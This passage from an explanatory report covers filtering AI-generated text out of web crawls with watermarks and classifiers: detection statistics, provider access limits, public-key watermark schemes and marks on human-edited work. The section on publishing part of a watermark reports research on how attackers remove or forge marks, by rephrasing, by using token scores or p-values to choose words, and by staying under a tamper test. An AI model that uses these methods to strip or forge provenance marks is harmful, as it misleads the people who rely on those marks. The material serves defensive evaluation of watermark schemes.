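Pooling weak evidence also works for a single website. Suppose a site has 200 articles, and after editing, each still scores an average of only 0.3 standard deviations higher on the detector than unmarked text. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the detector would flag about one article in 380. But the mean of all 200 scores would be 4.2 standard errors above the mean for unmarked text, which would happen by chance for about one unmarked site in 90,000.

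The developer then has to keep the whole site, drop it, or examine it more closely. Dropping it works best when the site publishes little except AI text, because dropping a mixed site would also remove human articles.

If every page on a site ends with the same company description, the detector should count that text only once. Repeated text is a worse problem for trained detectors. Visokay and colleagues found that false alarms clustered within sites, apparently because page templates triggered them. Pooling such scores by site would make a false alarm look more certain.

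A developer can estimate what share of a collection is synthetic without identifying which pages are. In the million-page example, the detector flags 8.0% of pages. Subtracting the false alarms and correcting for the detector's misses shows that 9.9% have a readable mark. Dividing by coverage and survival (0.6 × 0.5) recovers the true synthetic share of 33%. Even with a perfectly calibrated detector, this method requires a good estimate of coverage. If true coverage were 40% instead of 60%, the same flags would mean that about half of the pages were synthetic.

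### Who can run the detectors

Few dataset builders could run this filter today. Google bars bulk queries to its public SynthID Detector, which does not accept text. Rijo cites Google's figure of one million SynthID verification requests a day from all users. At that rate, checking a billion images would take nearly three years.

OpenAI's *Content provenance* guide describes a checking API that takes one image or audio file per request under strict rate limits, though organisations can apply for higher ones. OpenAI checks text only for approved organisations, which include AI research institutions, so a dataset project could apply. Anthropic offers its text detector in a private preview to groups such as regulators, journalists, fact-checkers and independent researchers, and to selected businesses that need to check their own Claude output. A rival laboratory that wants to remove synthetic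 text from a web crawl does not obviously fit any of these groups.

Each provider can still look for its own text, which is what Google wanted in 2011. But if a company's models generated a fifth of the synthetic text in a crawl and the company marked all of it, it would find only 8% of the crawl's synthetic text at the survival and detection rates used above. Removing that 8% might be enough to stop a model from learning its own habits, but most of the synthetic text would remain.

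### Publishing part of a watermark

Providers keep text detectors private mainly because attackers could use them to remove or forge marks. Milis, Sander and colleagues (2026) measured how much a public detector would help attackers in *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* They tried to remove marks from answers averaging 360 tokens and to forge marks on human answers. This table gives the success rates for Gumbel-max with two keys, both public, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

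| What the attacker learns from the detector | Removal by rephrasing | Removal by changing 10% of words | Forgery by rephrasing | Forgery by changing 10% of words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 82% | 7% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Only yes or no | 93% | 8% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| The score of every token | 99.5% | 98% | 6% | 48% |

Attackers can already remove most watermarks by rephrasing the text, without access to a detector, so a detector that gives only a yes-or-no answer helps them fairly little. Token scores are much more dangerous because they show which words to change. A published p-value reveals nearly as much, because an attacker can delete one word at a time and see how the p-value changes.

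Milis and colleagues propose publishing one of TextSeal's two keys and using each for about half the text. Anyone can test for the public key. The provider can test for both keys, which takes about half as many tokens to reach the same confidence as testing for the public key alone.

The provider can also check for tampering by comparing the scores from the public and private keys. In untouched text, neither score should be consistently higher. An attacker who can see only the public key will change that key's score much more than the private key's. To detect this, the provider subtracts one score from the other at each token and adds up the differences. It then randomly flips the signs of those differences many times to see how often chance would produce such a large gap.

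This defence is weaker against attackers who know about it and stop before the gap becomes obvious. In the most successful forgery of this kind, attackers changed 20% of the words and fooled the public detector 99.9% of the time. About 45% of the forgeries also passed both of the provider's tests. Attackers who rephrased text to remove the mark beat both tests 81% of the time without a detector, and informed attackers did so up to 99% of the time. The paper's conclusion that the risk is "real but bounded" is fair, but the bounds are loose for anyone who treats a mark as proof of authorship.

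Forged marks matter less for filtering, where each one makes the developer lose only one page. Judging by these tests, a bulk detection service that returned only yes or no would add hardly any risk of forgery, so the case for banning bulk checks seems weaker than the case for keeping token scores secret.

Other researchers want anyone to be able to verify a mark without being able to create one. *DHMark* (2026) uses public-key cryptography and a registry for this purpose. It claims to show only that provider-authorised evidence is present, not that the whole document is untouched. Milis and colleagues argue that earlier schemes based on digital signatures either need an unbroken stretch of the original text to survive or are impractical for predictable text.

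### Marks on human work

Even when a detector correctly finds Anthropic's mark, a developer may remove the wrong text, because the mark can also appear on human work that Claude only proofread, translated or summarised. For example, a Vietnamese engineer's article that Claude translated into English may contain facts that no model could have supplied, but the filter would treat it like one Claude wrote from a one-line prompt.

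A developer training translation software has good reason to leave out machine-translated articles, but one who wants new knowledge should probably keep them. A filter that deletes every marked page would also most affect people who use AI to write in a second language, which Dolezal and colleagues count among the benefits of AI text online. Keeping each document and recording the detection with it lets developers decide for each later project whether to use it.

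### Other ways to separate human and synthetic text

Trained classifiers need no cooperation from AI providers and work on text that never had a mark. On the million English pages above, a classifier with Open Pangram's error rates would remove about 239,000 of the 330,000 synthetic pages, along with about 30,000 human ones. The synthetic share would fall from 33% to 12%, compared with 27% for the watermark filter. This assumes that the classifier catches AI text on real pages at the same rate as in the benchmark, which nobody has shown. In languages other than English, the same classifier caught only 36% of AI text in the benchmark.

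Commercial classifiers seem better. Pangram 4 flagged only two of 20,100 pages that Common Crawl had captured before 2022, and caught 71% of the non-English benchmark texts. Pangram charges by the word, so Visokay and colleagues used its classifier only to check their method. Graphite found that the three commercial detectors it tested missed fewer than 2% of AI articles on average, but no human had edited those articles.

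Capture date is the most reliable evidence for older text, because it rules out every model released later. The date printed on a page is much weaker evidence, because the owner may have rewritten the page since. To measure false alarms, Graphite ran Pangram on articles dated 2020 to 2022 in a 2026 crawl, and Pangram flagged 1.8% of the articles. Some of those flagged may have been old articles with new AI text, which would help explain why the rate was much higher than for pages captured before 2022. Pew Research Center reports that only 10% to 15% of pages have a publication date in their code, and that those pages are not a random sample.

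A developer can also compare new pages with old crawls and keep passages that match. This preserves human writing that is still online, but it can't show whether new writing is human or synthetic, and a model needs new writing to learn about recent events.

Providers could identify new AI text by searching their logs for the exact words, even where a watermark is too weak to detect. But each log covers only one company and a limited period, and it contains private conversations that the provider can't simply hand to a dataset builder.

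Developers can avoid judging each page by choosing sources with little AI text. Visokay and colleagues estimate that 5.8% of .gov pages and 6.1% of .edu pages contain AI text, compared with 29.5% of .com pages. The share is 11.6% on the most central sites, which are those that other important sites link to most. But those sites provide only 2.7% of the pages, and a training set drawn from them would leave out most of the small businesses, clubs and personal sites on the web. Dolezal and colleagues suggest verifying human authorship with cryptographic signatures like C2PA's, but developers would have to trust signers not to sign text that a chatbot wrote.

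Even watermarks that identify only a small part of the synthetic text could make classifiers more useful. Visokay and colleagues had no web pages known to be AI-generated, so they had to estimate their detectors' misses from benchmarks. A provider could use its own watermark key to find thousands of web pages that carry its mark, then count how many a classifier catches. The result would come from real pages, though it would probably overstate the classifier's detection rate, because watermarks survive best on text with little or no editing.
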